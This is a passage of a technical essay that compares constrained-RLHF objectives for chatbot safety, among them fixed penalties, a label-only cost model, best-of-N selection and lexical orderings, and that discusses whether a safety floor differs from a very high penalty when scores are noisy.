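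Other results suggest the loophole matters. In *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) trained a Llama 2 chatbot under a similar limit. Its average cost was −0.58, just under the limit of 0, but the standard deviation was 16.70. If the costs followed a bell curve, about 49% of responses would exceed the limit. A more cautious version had an average cost of −9.47, but Liu and colleagues consider the first version the best because it met the limit with a higher average reward (4.26 against 2.90). They acknowledge that their objective takes little account of the spread of costs.

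### A fixed penalty

Pandit and colleagues replace the changing multiplier with a fixed one. Write $J_R$ for the average reward and $J_C$ for the average cost minus the limit. The goal becomes

$$\max_\pi \; J_R - \lambda \max(J_C,\, 0)$$

The paper calls harmlessness "non-negotiable", but its penalty applies only when the average exceeds the limit. A chatbot that gives a harmful response one time in ten would incur no penalty if its average stayed within the limit. The paper acknowledges that the objective doesn't enforce safety for each response, and argues that a worst-case limit would make training brittle.

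Their ablation varies the cost model and the training objective separately. Human reviewers judged one response to each prompt:

| Cost model | Objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adjusted multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| Label-only | Adjusted multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| Label-only | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The fixed penalty alone adds 6.3 percentage points to the share of safe responses, and the label-only cost model alone adds 11.3. Together they add 29.6, far more than the sum of their separate gains. Perhaps enforcing a limit more firmly helps little when the cost model flags the wrong responses. The prompts came from the team's own collection, so the size of the gain may not carry over to other prompts.

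Another advantage of the label-only model is that its costs are probabilities between 0 and 1, so an extremely safe limerick can't have a negative cost that offsets an unsafe response. If the probabilities are accurate, the average cost is the expected share of unsafe responses. A limit of 0.02 then allows about 2% of responses to be unsafe, and a limit of 0.5 allows half. This gives the limit a clear meaning, though it still isn't a floor for each response.

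With a penalty between 3 and 10, many responses to prompts designed to get around the chatbot's safeguards stayed unsafe. With a penalty of 30, the cost model scored every response as safe, but the chatbot became much less helpful.

Pandit and colleagues also apply a penalty to individual responses in best-of-N sampling. The system returns the response with the highest value of

$$r(x,y) - \lambda \max\big(c(x,y) - \ell,\, 0\big)$$

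where $c$ is the cost and $\ell$ the limit. Safe responses no longer offset harmful ones. On 80 prompts with ten responses each, an expert judged 76 of the chosen responses safe, compared with 49 for the Safe RLHF chatbot and cost model. But the system still needs a rule for declining when every response is over the limit.

### Is a floor just a very high price?

On one view, a floor is a price so high that nothing on offer can pay it. The mathematics of penalties supports this. Suppose average rewards can differ by at most $S$ points. A chatbot that exceeds the limit by $v$ pays $\lambda v$ and can gain at most $S$, so breaking the limit is worthwhile only if

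$$v < \frac{S}{\lambda}$$

If the highest and lowest rewards differ by $S = 20$ and the penalty is $\lambda = 200$, the best chatbot exceeds the limit by at most 0.1. A developer can therefore get as close to a strict limit as they like by making the penalty large enough. Pandit and colleagues prove a similar result using the largest absolute reward in place of $S$. Their proof works if rewards can't be negative, but Bradley-Terry scores can be, so $S$ is safer to use.

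On the other view, refusing a trade is different from asking for more in return. A pharmacist who won't approve an answer that recommends an overdose, however friendly it is, has no number of friendliness points in mind that would change her decision. Recording her refusal as a penalty of 200 points misdescribes it, because it implies that 201 points of friendliness would be enough, even if no answer ever scores that high.

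If the developer retrains the reward model and its scores spread out from a range of 20 points to a range of 200, the same penalty allows the chatbot to exceed the limit by 1 instead of 0.1, even though nobody has decided that safety matters less. A constraint rules out anything over the limit, whatever the scale of the scores.

A lexical ordering also avoids having to decide how much helpfulness is worth a given loss of safety. The system compares responses on safety first and uses helpfulness only to break ties. This is more extreme than a floor, because a refusal that is very slightly safer than a correct, carefully worded answer about a dose would win even if a pharmacist would approve both. A floor fits the idea of "good enough" better, because the system can choose between responses that meet the standard on their other merits.

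### Small risks and noisy scores

Risk is a problem for anyone who refuses to trade harm off against helpfulness. Every answer about a child's dose has some chance of being wrong. A rule that allows no chance of harm would reject them all, and a lexical ordering would pick the answer least likely to cause harm, so helpfulness would hardly ever matter.

One solution is to tolerate a small risk, for example by allowing an answer if its chance of being dangerous is at most 1%, but this doesn't limit the total risk across answers. If 100 independent answers each have a 0.9% chance of being dangerous, all of them pass, and the chance that at least one is dangerous is about 60%. A developer could therefore accept a total risk that they would reject in a single decision. A penalty proportional to expected harm handles this case more naturally, because the penalties add up across answers just as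 the expected harm does.

Defenders of the price view can also argue that tolerating a risk reveals a price. If a developer accepts a 0.9% chance of an overdose in return for 1 point of helpfulness, they seem to value avoiding an overdose at no more than about 111 points. The best reply is that accepting a risk differs from agreeing to a known harm. People drive to work despite a small chance of hitting a pedestrian, but it doesn't follow that they would run someone over for enough money. That reply seems right about what people mean when they refuse. But a chatbot's safeguards rely only on estimated probabilities, so a developer who rejects prices still has to choose how much risk to allow.

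Noisy scores make a very high penalty weight behave much like a constraint. With $\lambda = 200$, overestimating a borderline response's excess over the limit by 0.1 lowers its value by 20 points, the entire range of rewards in the example. A safe response mistakenly scored just over the limit therefore loses to almost any response scored under it. A lower weight reduces the penalty for such errors, but also for responses that really are slightly over the limit.

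A developer can protect a constraint against noise by moving the cut-off. Suppose errors in the cost follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1:

| True cost | Chance of passing with a cut-off of 0 | Chance of passing with a cut-off of −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (unsafe) | 31% | 7% |
| −0.5 (safe) | 69% | 31% |

Among responses that would otherwise have passed, the stricter cut-off rejects most of the unsafe ones but also more than half of the safe ones. Even a developer who regards the floor as absolute has to decide how many safe responses to reject in order to stop one unsafe response.
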